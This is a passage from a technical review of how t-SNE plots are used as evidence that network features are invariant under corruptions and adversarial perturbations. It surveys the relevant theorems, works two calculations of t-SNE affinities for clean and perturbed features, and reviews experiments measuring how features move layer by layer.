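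They also show that their filter lowers the contrastive loss, which does depend on features. For Gaussian noise at severity 5, the loss falls from 3.3 to 2.6, compared with 1.26 for clean images. But the method works by minimising this loss, so a lower value is not independent confirmation. In one of their own experiments, they optimised an unrestricted pattern of pixels instead of the small filter, and the loss dropped a great deal without any improvement in accuracy.

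*Deep Edge Filter* also measures how the filter changes the features of clean images. Fewer outputs in later layers are active, and the low frequencies become weaker. These measurements do not compare clean features with corrupted ones. So these four papers support robustness with accuracy on perturbed inputs, but give little evidence that the features are invariant.

### Three claims in one figure

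The papers use similar plots to claim that classes stay apart, that conditions overlap, and that one method's plot looks better than another's. Each claim needs different evidence, but the papers sometimes make all three in the same sentence. *Correlation-aware Adversarial Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (2019), for example, reports that its clusters "separate the categories while mixing the domains much more effectively" than those of simpler networks.

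A plot of perturbed inputs alone can give some evidence about whether classes stay apart, because that is a question of separability within one condition, but it can't show that the features are invariant. Suppose a perturbation adds the same vector $v$ to every feature vector. The distances between points stay the same, so t-SNE computes the same affinities and, from the same starting positions, draws the same picture. But the classifier's weighted sum for class $c$ changes from $w_c \cdot z + b_c$ to $w_c \cdot z + w_c \cdot v + b_c$. If $w_c \cdot v$ is much larger for one class than for the others, the classifier puts every image into that class. The existing network would then be nearly useless, even though a new classifier trained on the perturbed features would do as well as the old one did on clean images.

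To support the claim that two conditions overlap, a plot must show both in one layout, as the figure by Ganin, Lempitsky and their colleagues does. Marking each point's class as well as its condition could reveal a failure like the one the discrepancy penalty produced in *Associative Domain Adaptation*.

The comparison between methods is the least rigorous of the three. Part of the difference between two panels can come from the random start or from a perplexity that happens to suit one set of features better. The researchers also decide what to include. *Correlation-aware Adversarial Domain Adaptation and Generalization* plots 7 of the dataset's 31 categories to make the figure easier to read, which is reasonable but leaves 24 categories out of the comparison. A method can also improve on other methods while its features remain far from invariant, as the error rates above illustrate.

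### What surveys of the practice cover

Surveys show that embedding plots are common and that authors often choose the embedding method without much discussion. Draganov and Dohn list 45 articles that embed a network's learned features. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the study of interactive graphics for data analysis. They found t-SNE in 75 and UMAP in 31, and 44% gave no reason for the choice of method.

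Jeon and colleagues distinguish seven tasks for which analysts use such plots. One is judging how separable the classes are, and they consider t-SNE and UMAP unsuited to it. Readers of the robustness figures above have to make this same judgment. One reason to agree with Jeon and colleagues is that t-SNE's kernel can open gaps between groups that are barely separate.

Neither sample measures how often robustness papers use a plot as evidence of invariance. Draganov and Dohn collected examples of a common practice, and the other sample comes from visual analytics, a field with different aims. The individual cases don't provide a rate either, because they were not chosen at random. Estimating one would require defining a sample of robustness papers and recording, for each plot, whether clean and perturbed inputs share a layout and which of the three claims the text makes.

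## What has been proved about t-SNE plots

A reader who uses a t-SNE plot as evidence infers the arrangement of the feature vectors from the arrangement of the dots. The first theorems about t-SNE concern the opposite direction, proving that if the feature vectors form well-separated clusters, the plot will show those clusters too. Later theorems address the reader's inference, and most of them are negative results.

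### From separated clusters to a clustered plot

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies every affinity $p_{ij}$ by a factor, here $\beta$. They assume that any two points $i$ and $j$ in the same cluster $C$ satisfy

$$p_{ij} \ge \frac{1}{10\, n\, |C|},$$

where $n$ is the number of points and $|C|$ the size of the cluster. A typical point has about $1/n$ of the total affinity. Divided evenly within its cluster, that would be about $1/(n|C|)$ per pair, so the condition requires every pair to have at least a tenth of an even share. With small starting positions and suitable values of $\beta$ and the step size $h$, each cluster then shrinks exponentially fast in the plot until its diameter is at most

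$$c\, h \left( \beta \sum_{j \notin C} p_{ij} + \frac{1}{n} \right)$$

for some constant $c$. The sum is a point's affinity with all other clusters. It is close to zero for well-separated data, and the cluster contracts to a tiny ball. For poorly separated data the bound is so large that it conveys nothing.

This leaves open whether two clusters might shrink onto the same spot, which Linderman and Steinerberger consider extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled it out under stronger conditions. For some $\gamma > 0$ and some number $b_\ell$ for each cluster $\ell$, the data must satisfy the following:

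- Within cluster $\ell$, every squared distance is at least $b_\ell/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within squared distance $b_\ell$.
- Between clusters $\ell$ and $m$, every squared distance is at least $(1 + \gamma \log n)\max(b_\ell, b_m)$.

With 10,000 points and $\gamma = 0.1$, squared distances within a cluster must be at least $0.91\,b_\ell$, and those between two clusters must be at least 1.92 times the larger of their $b_\ell$ values. If, in addition, no cluster is very small and the settings are right, every cluster is visible with probability at least 99% over the random start. Arora and colleagues call a cluster visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot outside the cluster.

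The result holds for Gaussian clusters with variance 1 along each of $d$ axes if their centres are at least about $d^{1/4}$ apart (ignoring logarithmic factors), even though the points lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from their own centre. For 512 features, these distances are 4.8 and 22.6. So t-SNE can correctly show a separation that a PCA plot would hide.

The settings are less realistic. Both theorems cover only early exaggeration, and t-SNE runs for hundreds of iterations afterwards. Arora and colleagues require an exaggeration factor $\beta$ well above $k^2 \sqrt{n} \log n$ for $k$ clusters, which is about 3,700 for two clusters and 10,000 points. The usual factor is 4 or 12. They also require $k$ to be small compared with $n^{1/5}$, which is 6.3 for 10,000 points, so their theorem does not cover the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images in ten classes. Linderman and Steinerberger allow a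 wider range of factors and step sizes, and common settings meet their requirement for up to roughly 20,000 points. But *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) gives numerical examples in which the plot at the end of early exaggeration differs significantly from the finished one, so a guarantee for the first need not hold for the second.

Linderman and Steinerberger also showed that t-SNE in this phase behaves like spectral clustering, a family of methods that group points using a matrix of their similarities. They point out that an analyst who confirms a t-SNE plot with spectral clustering may therefore be running much the same computation twice. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) credits Cai and Ma (2022) with an asymptotic proof of the link between t-SNE and spectral clustering.

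These results show that separated data give separated plots, but they don't rule out separated plots of data that are hardly separated. Linderman and Steinerberger do make one claim about inferring from the plot to the data, that for a large enough $\beta$ the number of clusters in the plot equals the number in the data. This claim applies to data already known to be clustered, and whether the data are clustered is usually what a robustness researcher hopes to learn from the plot.

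### Do real data meet the conditions?

In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) checked both sets of conditions on data they regard as well clustered. They counted the within-cluster pairs that violate Linderman and Steinerberger's condition. They tested Arora and colleagues' between-cluster condition with values of $\gamma$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, and the last column gives the lowest violation rate they found.

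| Dataset | Affinity too low, perplexity 30 | Affinity too low, perplexity 500 | Clusters too close, best $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL20 (photographs of objects) | 9.7% | 0.01% | 52.6% |
| DIGITS (handwritten digits) | 30.4% | 0.1% | 82.9% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 65.2% | 13.7% | 98.7% |
| IJCNN (engine data) | 82.6% | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| SHUTTLE (space shuttle data) | 89.9% | 51.2% | 95.9% |

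The high rates at perplexity 30 are unsurprising because each point then has only about 30 effective neighbours, so in a class of a thousand images, most pairs get almost no affinity. Raising the perplexity helps, but Yang and colleagues report that it also blurs the boundaries between clusters.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a plot can be correct even when the data violate them. Linderman and Steinerberger show t-SNE separating MNIST digits, which violate their assumption. The theorems give no guarantee either way for such data.

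t-SNE can fail to show clusters that are present in the data. Yang and colleagues present five datasets, with between 58,000 and 11 million points, in which t-SNE shows no major clusters, although the affinity matrix has clear blocks of high values along the diagonal when its rows and columns are sorted by cluster. On the three smallest datasets, they varied the perplexity from 10 to 150 and tried output kernels with lighter tails, but the clusters still did not appear. Better optimisation algorithms often reached a lower value of the t-SNE objective but did not reveal the clusters either. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, did reveal them, and its layouts had a *higher* value of the t-SNE objective. The problem therefore seems to be the objective, not how well it is minimised. Groups that merge in a t-SNE plot may still be distinct in the feature space.

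### A constant that cancels

The opposite error is a plot with clearer clusters than the data. To measure how clear clusters are, Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score. For a point $i$ in cluster $C$, let

$$a(i) = \frac{1}{|C|-1} \sum_{\substack{j \in C \\ j \ne i}} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert, \qquad b(i) = \min_{C' \ne C} \frac{1}{|C'|} \sum_{j \in C'} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert,$$

so that $a(i)$ is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b(i)$ the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score of the point is

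$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}},$$

and the score of a dataset is the average over its points. It ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that clusters are tight compared with the gaps between them, and a value near 0 means that points are hardly closer to their own cluster than to the next.

The central lemma concerns a second dataset in which every squared distance is larger by the same constant $K$. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the original data. The affinities in the second dataset are

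$$p'_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + K)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + K)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-K/2\sigma_i^2}\, e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-K/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}.$$

The constant cancels at every bandwidth, so the perplexity search also finds the same bandwidths as before. t-SNE positions the dots using only the affinities, so the two datasets have the same loss function and the same stationary plots, which are the layouts where the gradient is zero and gradient descent stops.

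Such a second dataset always exists. One way to build it is to give each point a new axis of its own, at right angles to all the others, and move the point a distance $\sqrt{K/2}$ along it. The squared distance between any two points then grows by $K/2 + K/2 = K$.

Suppose the data consist of two equal groups, with a distance of 1 between any two points in the same group and 2 between points in different groups. The silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 100 to each squared distance turns 1 and 4 into 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20 and the score falls to 0.015. In the feature space, points in different groups are now barely further apart than points in the same group, but the t-SNE plot is exactly the same.

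Bergam and colleagues combine this shift with a rescaling, which also leaves the affinities unchanged. They prove that for any dataset, any division into clusters for which the score is defined, and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is $\varepsilon$ times the original and whose stationary plots are identical at every perplexity. To prove this, they shrink the data while increasing the constant. All distances approach the same value, so the score moves continuously towards 0 and takes every value between the original and 0.

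It follows that even a perfect plot says little about the strength of the clustering. For two clusters of equal size, Bergam and colleagues construct datasets with every silhouette score between 0 and 1 that all share one optimal plot, in which each cluster is a single dot and the score is 1. (The construction requires a perplexity above $n/2 - 1$. At lower settings the optimal gap between the two dots is infinite, which is hardly reassuring.)

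They also made an impostor from real measurements of gene activity in 2,638 single cells. They scaled down the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and built a new set of points from the results using multidimensional scaling, a standard method for recovering coordinates from distances. The t-SNE plot of the new points is practically indistinguishable from the original, but a heat map of the distances between them shows much weaker clusters.

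### Nearly equal distances, different plots

The same lemma implies that t-SNE is unstable for some data. A dataset's distances can be made as close as desired to those of a regular simplex, a set of points that are all equally far apart, without changing its plot. Two datasets can therefore have almost the same distances but completely different plots. Bergam and colleagues prove this for any two plots that t-SNE can produce from $n$ points and for any tolerance, however small. They also changed the squared distances of a 200-point simplex by at most 1% and obtained strikingly different plots.

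A 1% difference can matter so much because t-SNE searches for a bandwidth. If all squared distances lie between 1 and 1.01, the search narrows the kernel until that small range is enough to distinguish neighbours from non-neighbours.

Li and Mossel prove that when the data points form an exact simplex, and so are all equidistant, the plot that minimizes t-SNE's loss puts them all in the same place. They prove a similar result for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are approximately equidistant. If all points share one fixed bandwidth, the plot that minimizes the loss packs nearly all of them into a tiny ball.

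This seems to conflict with the favourable theorems, and Li and Mossel examine the conflict using a sphere with a thin band around the equator removed. Their theorem still predicts a collapse, while the result of Arora and colleagues suggests that the two caps should separate. In numerical examples, both mostly happen. The dots lie very close together, and enlarging the plot shows two groups, one per cap, but within each group most dots have a false neighbour close by. Plotting software usually enlarges the plot automatically, so a reader would not notice the collapse.

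The instability theorem is about specially constructed pairs of datasets, so it does not imply that every small change in a network's features will produce a very different plot. When distances vary widely, small changes in them cause only small changes in the affinities. But distances in high-dimensional data tend to be similar, and Bergam and colleagues argue that many real datasets are close enough to a simplex for the instability to matter.

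### One added point

Adding a single point can also make clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two-cluster structure in the plot disappeared. A PCA plot of the 401 points just shows the new point in the middle.

The damage is possible because the middle of a high-dimensional cluster is nearly empty. In 2000 dimensions, if each coordinate has variance 1, two points from the same cluster are about $\sqrt{4000} \approx 63$ apart, but each is only about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ from the cluster's centre. Unless the clusters are very far apart, a point is also closer to the overall mean than to any other member of its cluster. A point added there therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and takes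 up affinity that used to connect points within a cluster.

At a perplexity of 1 the effect is total, because all of each point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues compare a simplex, whose silhouette score is 0 for any division, with a two-cluster dataset that scores 0.42. Once a point is added at the mean of each, the two datasets have identical affinities, so they cannot be distinguished by their t-SNE plots. Bergam and colleagues have no proof for ordinary perplexities, but in their experiments the damage persisted there and in samples of up to 5,000 points.

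A test on real data used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model. Adding 220 points, each an average of a cluster centre and ten random articles, reduced the silhouette score of the original articles in the plot by about half. These points were designed to disrupt the plot, and nothing suggests that ordinary test sets contain many like them.

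### Distant points come back

When Bergam and colleagues instead added 1,100 points far away from the articles, the five clusters in the plot did not deteriorate. This is welcome if the plot is meant to show the topics, but it also means that the plot did not show how far away a third of the input points were.

To state this precisely, they define the outlier number of a dataset. It is the largest $\alpha$ for which a flat boundary can separate one point from all the others with a margin of at least $\alpha$ times the diameter of the others (a diameter below 1 counts as 1). They prove that no stationary t-SNE plot has an outlier number above 3.266, plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. This holds for any input, even one with an outlier a million diameters away. (One sentence in the paper gives the limit as about 3.6, but the theorem and its proof give 3.266.)

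The proof compares two sums. In the data, the affinities of the outlier add up to at least $1/(2n)$, however remote it is. In the plot, they add up to at most

$$\frac{1}{2 + (n-2)\,\dfrac{1 + g^2}{1 + D^2}},$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the other dots and $g$ is the distance from the outlier to the nearest of them. For $D = 1$ and $g = 10$, this is about $1/(50n)$, a twenty-fifth of the affinity in the data. The attraction on the dot then outweighs the repulsion, so the gradient is not zero and the dot moves inwards.

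In practice, t-SNE suppresses outliers much more than the theorem requires. The plots in the experiments seldom had outlier numbers above 0.2, and some outliers ended up among the other dots. One experiment used 5,050 financial transactions, of which 50 were fraudulent and lay apart from the rest. PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the legitimate transactions.

The theorem covers only a single isolated point. A large group of points that has moved far away together can form its own cluster, because its members have one another as neighbours.

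### What the negative results leave standing

Adding a constant to all squared distances does not change their order, so each point in an impostor dataset has the same nearest neighbours as in the original. A classifier that assigns each point the majority label of its neighbours would make the same predictions on both. The impostor result therefore weakens claims about how far apart groups are more than claims about which points are neighbours.

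Classes with a low silhouette score can still be easy to tell apart. When each point moves along a new axis of its own, the original coordinates don't change, so a linear classifier that uses only those coordinates works as well as before. In this case, t-SNE exaggerates the size of the gap between the classes relative to their spread, but the plot may still correctly show that a classifier could separate them.

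The exact construction may also need $n - 1$ dimensions for an impostor of $n$ points. For 10,000 images, that is 9,999 dimensions, while the network might have only 512 features. Bergam and colleagues do not show that an exact impostor exists in a space of a given smaller dimension.

Independent Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ in each of 512 features adds a nearly constant amount, about $1{,}024\,s^2$, to every squared distance. This amount varies by only about 6% from pair to pair, apart from a cross term that averages to zero. t-SNE largely ignores such an addition. Bergam and colleagues plotted two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances grew more alike as the dimension increased, but the plots still showed the same two clusters. This invariance helps an analyst find groups hidden under noise, but it also means the plot doesn't show how large the noise is compared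 with the gap between the groups.

Many analysts run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact invariance. PCA discards most of the extra directions that hold the constant, so the amount that remains differs between pairs of points. This reduces the problem, but for 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores after PCA.

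Their results for UMAP come from experiments, not proofs. UMAP plots of the single-cell data and the impostor also showed similar clusters, though in different positions, and UMAP was just as unstable near a simplex. A single added point disrupted UMAP less than t-SNE, but UMAP placed outliers even deeper inside clusters. The two methods behave similarly because UMAP subtracts each point's nearest-neighbour distance, which cancels any constant added to the plain distances, much as t-SNE cancels a constant added to the squared distances.

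### Limits of any two-dimensional plot

Some of the loss occurs with any algorithm. If 10,000 dots lie in a disc of radius 1, at least two of them must be within about 0.02 of each other, because the disc has no room for wider spacing. Li and Mossel extend this argument to random points on a high-dimensional sphere and show that any map into a disc places nearly every point close to another that was far from it on the sphere.

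In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) ask how many dimensions a plot needs to keep neighbours together and other points apart. They represent the data as a graph whose edges join neighbouring points. A layout preserves the graph at level $\alpha$ if, for some radius $r$, every pair of neighbours is less than $r$ apart and every other pair is at least $\alpha r$ apart. At $\alpha = 1$, a reader could recover every edge by measuring distances in the plot. At lower values, some non-neighbours can be closer together than some neighbours.

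For almost all graphs, the required number of dimensions grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, even if $\alpha$ is well below 1. Exact recovery in ordinary Euclidean space requires far more dimensions, at least $n/15 - 1/4$ for almost all graphs, which is about 666 for 10,000 points.

"Almost all graphs" refers to graphs in which any two points are neighbours with probability one half, and the neighbour graph of a classifier's features is very different. A graph in which every point has the same small number of neighbours is a better model. Snoeck and colleagues prove a bound for such graphs that also grows with $n$, though slightly more slowly than $\log n$. But with 10,000 points, 30 neighbours each and $\alpha = 1$, their formula gives a minimum of only 1.6 dimensions, which does not rule out a flat plot. The theorem shows that the minimum dimension grows with $n$, but for test sets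 of the usual size it does not prove that a particular figure must be wrong.

Snoeck and colleagues obtain similar bounds for graphs with pronounced clusters. If points within a cluster are often but not always neighbours, the required dimension still grows with $\log n$. At $\alpha > 1$, it grows with $\log n$ even when all points in a cluster are neighbours, because their links to other clusters differ. Snoeck and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorem of Arora and colleagues, because that theorem concerns the overall arrangement of clusters and theirs concerns individual neighbours. A plot can therefore place every class correctly and still put the wrong images next to each other.

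## Two worked calculations with clean and perturbed features

Two small examples apply the t-SNE affinity formula to pairs of clean and perturbed features, because the datasets behind the negative results on t-SNE do not consist of images and their corrupted copies. In the first example, the affinities favour overlap between clean and perturbed points even though every feature vector moves a long way. In the second, they favour separate islands even though the classifier's outputs stay exactly the same. The data are invented and the arithmetic is original to this text.

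Both examples start from 100 clean feature vectors, 50 in each of two classes. Any two points are 10 apart if they belong to the same class and 20 apart if they don't (squared distances of 100 and 400). One way to construct such data is to place each point $\sqrt{50}$ along its own axis, then separate the two classes by $\sqrt{300}$ along one further axis. Each clean point has one perturbed copy, and both examples use a joint fit, which computes a single embedding from all 200 points.

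In van der Maaten and Hinton's affinity formula, a neighbour at distance $d$ has a weight proportional to $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, so each neighbour's share of the total weight depends only on differences between squared distances. Both examples fix $2\sigma^2$ at 100 for every point, so adding 100 to a neighbour's squared distance divides its weight by $e$, about 2.7.

### Case A: every copy moves in its own direction

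Suppose each perturbed copy moves by a noise vector of squared length 900, at right angles to all the other noise vectors and to all differences between clean points. Each copy is then 30 from its original, which is further than the distance between points of different classes. By Pythagoras, squared distances grow by 900 between a perturbed copy and a clean point, and by 1,800 between two perturbed copies.

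Landa, Coifman and Kluger (2020) show in *Doubly-Stochastic Normalization of the Gaussian Kernel is Robust to Heteroskedastic Noise* that independent noise behaves this way in high dimensions, provided it does not concentrate in a few directions. The squared distance between two points then grows by the sum of the squared lengths of their noise vectors. Case A can occur exactly in a space with 512 features, since the construction needs only 201 axes.

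From a perturbed point, the smallest squared distance is 900, so every weight contains the factor $e^{-9}$, which cancels. These weights and shares remain:

| Neighbours of a perturbed point | Number | Squared distance | Weight of each | Share of affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its clean original | 1 | 900 | $1$ | 5.0% |
| other clean points, same class | 49 | 1,000 | $e^{-1}$ | 90.4% |
| clean points, other class | 50 | 1,300 | $e^{-4}$ | 4.6% |
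| perturbed points, same class | 49 | 1,900 | $e^{-10}$ | 0.01% |
| perturbed points, other class | 50 | 2,200 | $e^{-13}$ | 0.0006% |

About 95% of a perturbed point's affinity goes to clean points of the same class and only about 0.01% to other perturbed points. The affinities therefore pull each perturbed dot towards the clean cluster of its class. Because this happens even though pointwise invariance fails for every input, overlap in the plot does not establish that invariance.

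Distributional invariance fails too, because two perturbed points of the same class are about 44 apart instead of 10. Prediction invariance still holds if the classifier's weights lie along the axis that separates the classes, because the noise then does not affect its outputs.

The perturbed points are pulled towards the clean points because t-SNE makes each point's affinities sum to 1, however remote the point is. Only 0.013% of a clean point's affinity goes to the 100 perturbed points combined, because the other clean points are much closer. t-SNE then averages the affinities from both directions, and half of the total falls on clean-perturbed pairs. Nearly all the rest falls on clean-clean pairs, with 0.006% on perturbed-perturbed pairs. If t-SNE divided all weights by one sum over every pair, clean-perturbed pairs would receive only 0.03% of the total.

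After the averaging, the points no longer have equal total affinities, and their perplexities no longer match the chosen value. *SNEkhorn* (Van Assel, Vayer and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the main drawbacks of t-SNE's affinities. In Case A, a clean point has about three times the total affinity of a perturbed one.

### Unequal noise in an actual t-SNE plot

Landa and colleagues ran t-SNE on simulated data with a similar imbalance. They simulated the activity of 4,000 genes in each of 1,000 cells, split evenly between two types. The noise in all cells of the first type and half of the second had a squared length roughly ten times that in the remaining 250 cells. At perplexities of 10, 30 and 100, the plots showed no noticeable separation between the two types.

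This happened because row-by-row normalisation of the affinities made the low-noise cells appear most similar to all the others, including cells of the other type. Case A contains the same distortion, since a perturbed point is closer to clean points of the *other* class (squared distance 1,300) than to perturbed points of its own (1,900). If the clean points of its own class were left out of the plot, 99.7% of its affinity would go to clean points of the other class.

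Landa and colleagues propose a different normalisation that rescales the weights until every row and column sums to 1. This cancels the noise terms, and their modified t-SNE separates the two cell types clearly. The method suits biologists who want to distinguish cell types despite measurement noise, but it would be the wrong choice for testing invariance, because in Case A it would produce exactly the same affinities as if the copies had never moved.

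Plotting the perturbed points in a separate panel also hides the noise. In Case A, the noise adds 1,800 to every squared distance between perturbed points. Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change t-SNE's affinities, so the perturbed panel has the same affinities as the clean one.

### Case B: every copy moves by the same vector

Now suppose every copy moves by the same vector $v$, with squared length 500, so that each copy is about 22 away from its original. Suppose also that $v$ is at right angles to the classifier's weight vectors and to all differences between clean points, including the difference between the classes.

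The perturbation adds 500 to the squared distance between a perturbed point and a clean one, but it doesn't change the distance between two perturbed points because it moves both together.

| Neighbours of a perturbed point | Number | Squared distance | Weight of each | Share of affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its clean original | 1 | 500 | $e^{-5}$ | 0.04% |
| other clean points, same class | 49 | 600 | $e^{-6}$ | 0.64% |
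| clean points, other class | 50 | 900 | $e^{-9}$ | 0.03% |
| perturbed points, same class | 49 | 100 | $e^{-1}$ | 94.5% |
| perturbed points, other class | 50 | 400 | $e^{-4}$ | 4.8% |

About 99.3% of a perturbed point's affinity is with other perturbed points, and the same share of a clean point's affinity is with other clean points. With these affinities, the plot will tend to show four islands, one for each combination of class and condition. A perturbed point also has seven times as much affinity with perturbed points of the other class as with clean points of its own class, so the islands are likely to be grouped by condition. A reader could easily conclude that the perturbation affects the network's features more than the class does.

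The classifier's outputs have not changed, because $w_c \cdot v = 0$ for every class $c$. Clean and perturbed features can therefore separate in the plot without any change in prediction.

Vectors like $v$ exist in ordinary networks. Ten classes have ten weight vectors, which span at most ten directions in a space of 512, so at least 502 directions have no effect on the outputs. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) proves a related result for language models answering multiple-choice questions. With four possible answers, at most four dimensions of a change in the model's internal vector affect the answer scores, of the 2,047 to 4,095 dimensions in which it can change. A large change can therefore have almost no effect on the choice. Neither result shows whether real corruptions move features mainly in such directions.

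### From a fixed bandwidth to a finished plot

An actual t-SNE run fixes the perplexity instead of $\sigma$. In these examples, the fixed $\sigma$ gives perplexities of 59 for perturbed points and 60 for clean ones in Case A, and 62 for all points in Case B. A run at a perplexity of about 60 would therefore start from nearly the same affinities.

Other settings would change the shares but not the order of the neighbours. Mohebi, Bied and Lijffijt (2026), in *How smoothing the affinity matrix affects neighborhood preservation in t-SNE*, show that rescaling a point's bandwidth amounts to raising its affinities to a power and normalising them again. This makes large affinities more or less dominant without changing the ranking. A perturbed point's nearest neighbours are the 100 clean points in Case A and the 99 other perturbed points in Case B.

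Software often sharpens the contrast. Mohebi and colleagues note that common implementations keep about three times as many neighbours as the perplexity and set the remaining affinities to zero. At the usual perplexity of 30, that leaves 90 neighbours. For a perturbed point, all 90 are clean in Case A and perturbed in Case B.

At this setting, the search would narrow the kernel of a perturbed point in Case A until $2\sigma^2$ is about 34. The point's clean original would then receive 28% of its affinity, and the other clean points of its class would receive nearly all the rest. A clean point in either case has 49 equally near neighbours. These share the affinity equally however narrow the kernel becomes, so the perplexity stays above 49 and the search cannot bring it down to 30. This problem comes from the idealised data, since real distances are less regular.

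A very high perplexity can reduce the separation in Case B. Each point has only 99 neighbours in its own condition, so any perplexity above 99 forces it to have some affinity with points in the other condition. With thousands of images per condition, the usual perplexity settings are far below the corresponding limit.

Even exact affinities do not determine where the dots end up, because the layout also depends on the random start and the optimisation settings. In Case A, if clean and perturbed dots were evenly mixed, about a quarter of the affinity in the plot would fall on pairs of perturbed dots, but almost none of the affinity in the data does. The perturbed dots therefore repel one another while the clean dots attract them, and the affinities alone do not resolve this conflict.

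One plausible compromise is a compact clean cluster with the perturbed dots scattered around its edge. Bergam and colleagues observed in experiments that t-SNE often places outliers at the edges of clusters. A reader might describe such a plot as overlap or as a halo, but could not tell from it that the copies had moved by 30.

### When both kinds of movement occur

Real perturbations can combine both kinds of movement. *Mint* (2025), which adapts vision-language models to corrupted images, represents an image's features as a class part, a part irrelevant to the class, a systematic shift and noise. The systematic shift, a fixed vector multiplied by the severity of the corruption, corresponds to Case B, and the noise corresponds to Case A.

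Let $a^2$ be the squared length of a copy's individual movement and $b^2$ that of the shared movement, again with all directions at right angles. From a perturbed point, the squared distances to clean points grow by $a^2 + b^2$, and those to other perturbed points by $2a^2$. With the same bandwidth as before, the share of its affinity that goes to clean points is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.95\, e^{(b^2 - a^2)/100}}.$$

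The share depends on the difference between the two squared lengths, whatever their total:

| Individual movement $a^2$ | Shared movement $b^2$ | Distance moved | Affinity with clean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 51.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 74.1% |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 27.9% |
| 600 | 400 | 31.6 | 88.6% |
| 400 | 600 | 31.6 | 12.5% |
| 900 | 900 | 42.4 | 51.3% |

In the last row, the copies have moved more than twice the distance between the classes, yet the share is the same as if they had not moved. In the two rows above it, the movements are equally long but have opposite effects on the affinities. If the noise in *Mint*'s model stayed constant while the severity rose, the affinities could favour overlap at low severity and separate islands at high severity, even if the kind of corruption did not change.

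The two kinds of movement also need different corrections. *NEO* (2025) subtracts the running average of the corrupted features from each corrupted feature vector before classification. In Case B, centring both the clean and perturbed features this way would put every copy exactly on its original. In Case A, the 100 noise vectors point in different directions and nearly cancel in the average, so the correction would reduce the squared movement only from 900 to 891.

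Whether the shared part dominates may depend on which features a researcher plots. In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) found that it dominates at almost every layer when they average an image's features into one vector, but not in the features of individual image patches. If the same holds for a classifier's averaged features, the formula predicts that clean and perturbed images will form separate clusters, whether or not the classifier's predictions change.

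## Experiments that measure how features move under perturbation

The two worked calculations showed how t-SNE would treat particular assumed movements. Several experiments have measured how features move in trained networks. They differ in the network, layer, perturbation and measure of movement they use, and one measures movement in the plot itself.

### A score read off the plot

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, looked for the layers at which an adversarial attack begins to separate images from their perturbed copies. They tested two networks trained on CIFAR-10 without defences. One was a hand-designed Wide ResNet with 28 convolutional layers, and the other was DENSER, a network with 10 convolutional layers produced by evolutionary search. They drew 5,000 images from the test set ten times and attacked those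 that the network classified correctly. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 (the $L_\infty$ condition) or the whole image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 (the $L_2$ condition). In both conditions, accuracy fell from about 94% to almost zero.

For each layer, they ran t-SNE on the clean and perturbed features at perplexity 50. If $y_i$ is the dot of clean image $i$, $y_i'$ the dot of its perturbed copy and $c_i$ its class, their score is

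$$S = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\left\{\, i : \lVert y_i - y_i' \rVert < \min_{j:\, c_j \ne c_i} \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert \right\},$$

the share of images whose copy lies nearer in the plot than the nearest clean image of another class. Unlike the plots in most robustness papers, this score keeps the pairs together.

The score is close to 1 in the early layers of both networks and close to 0 in the last ones. In the Wide ResNet, the score falls most steeply in the last of three groups of layers. In DENSER under the $L_2$ attack, it stays high until shortly before the end of the network. Valentim and colleagues conclude that the damage begins while the network is still extracting features, before the final classification step.

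Both ends of this curve are plausible even without evidence from t-SNE. The attacks change an image very little compared with the difference between two photographs, so the first layers should give a copy nearly the same features as its original. A low score in the last layer is almost unavoidable, because a successful attack by definition moves the network's outputs into the region of another class. Readers could learn something new from the scores for the layers in between. A check in the feature space matters most for those layers, but Valentim and colleagues do not report one.

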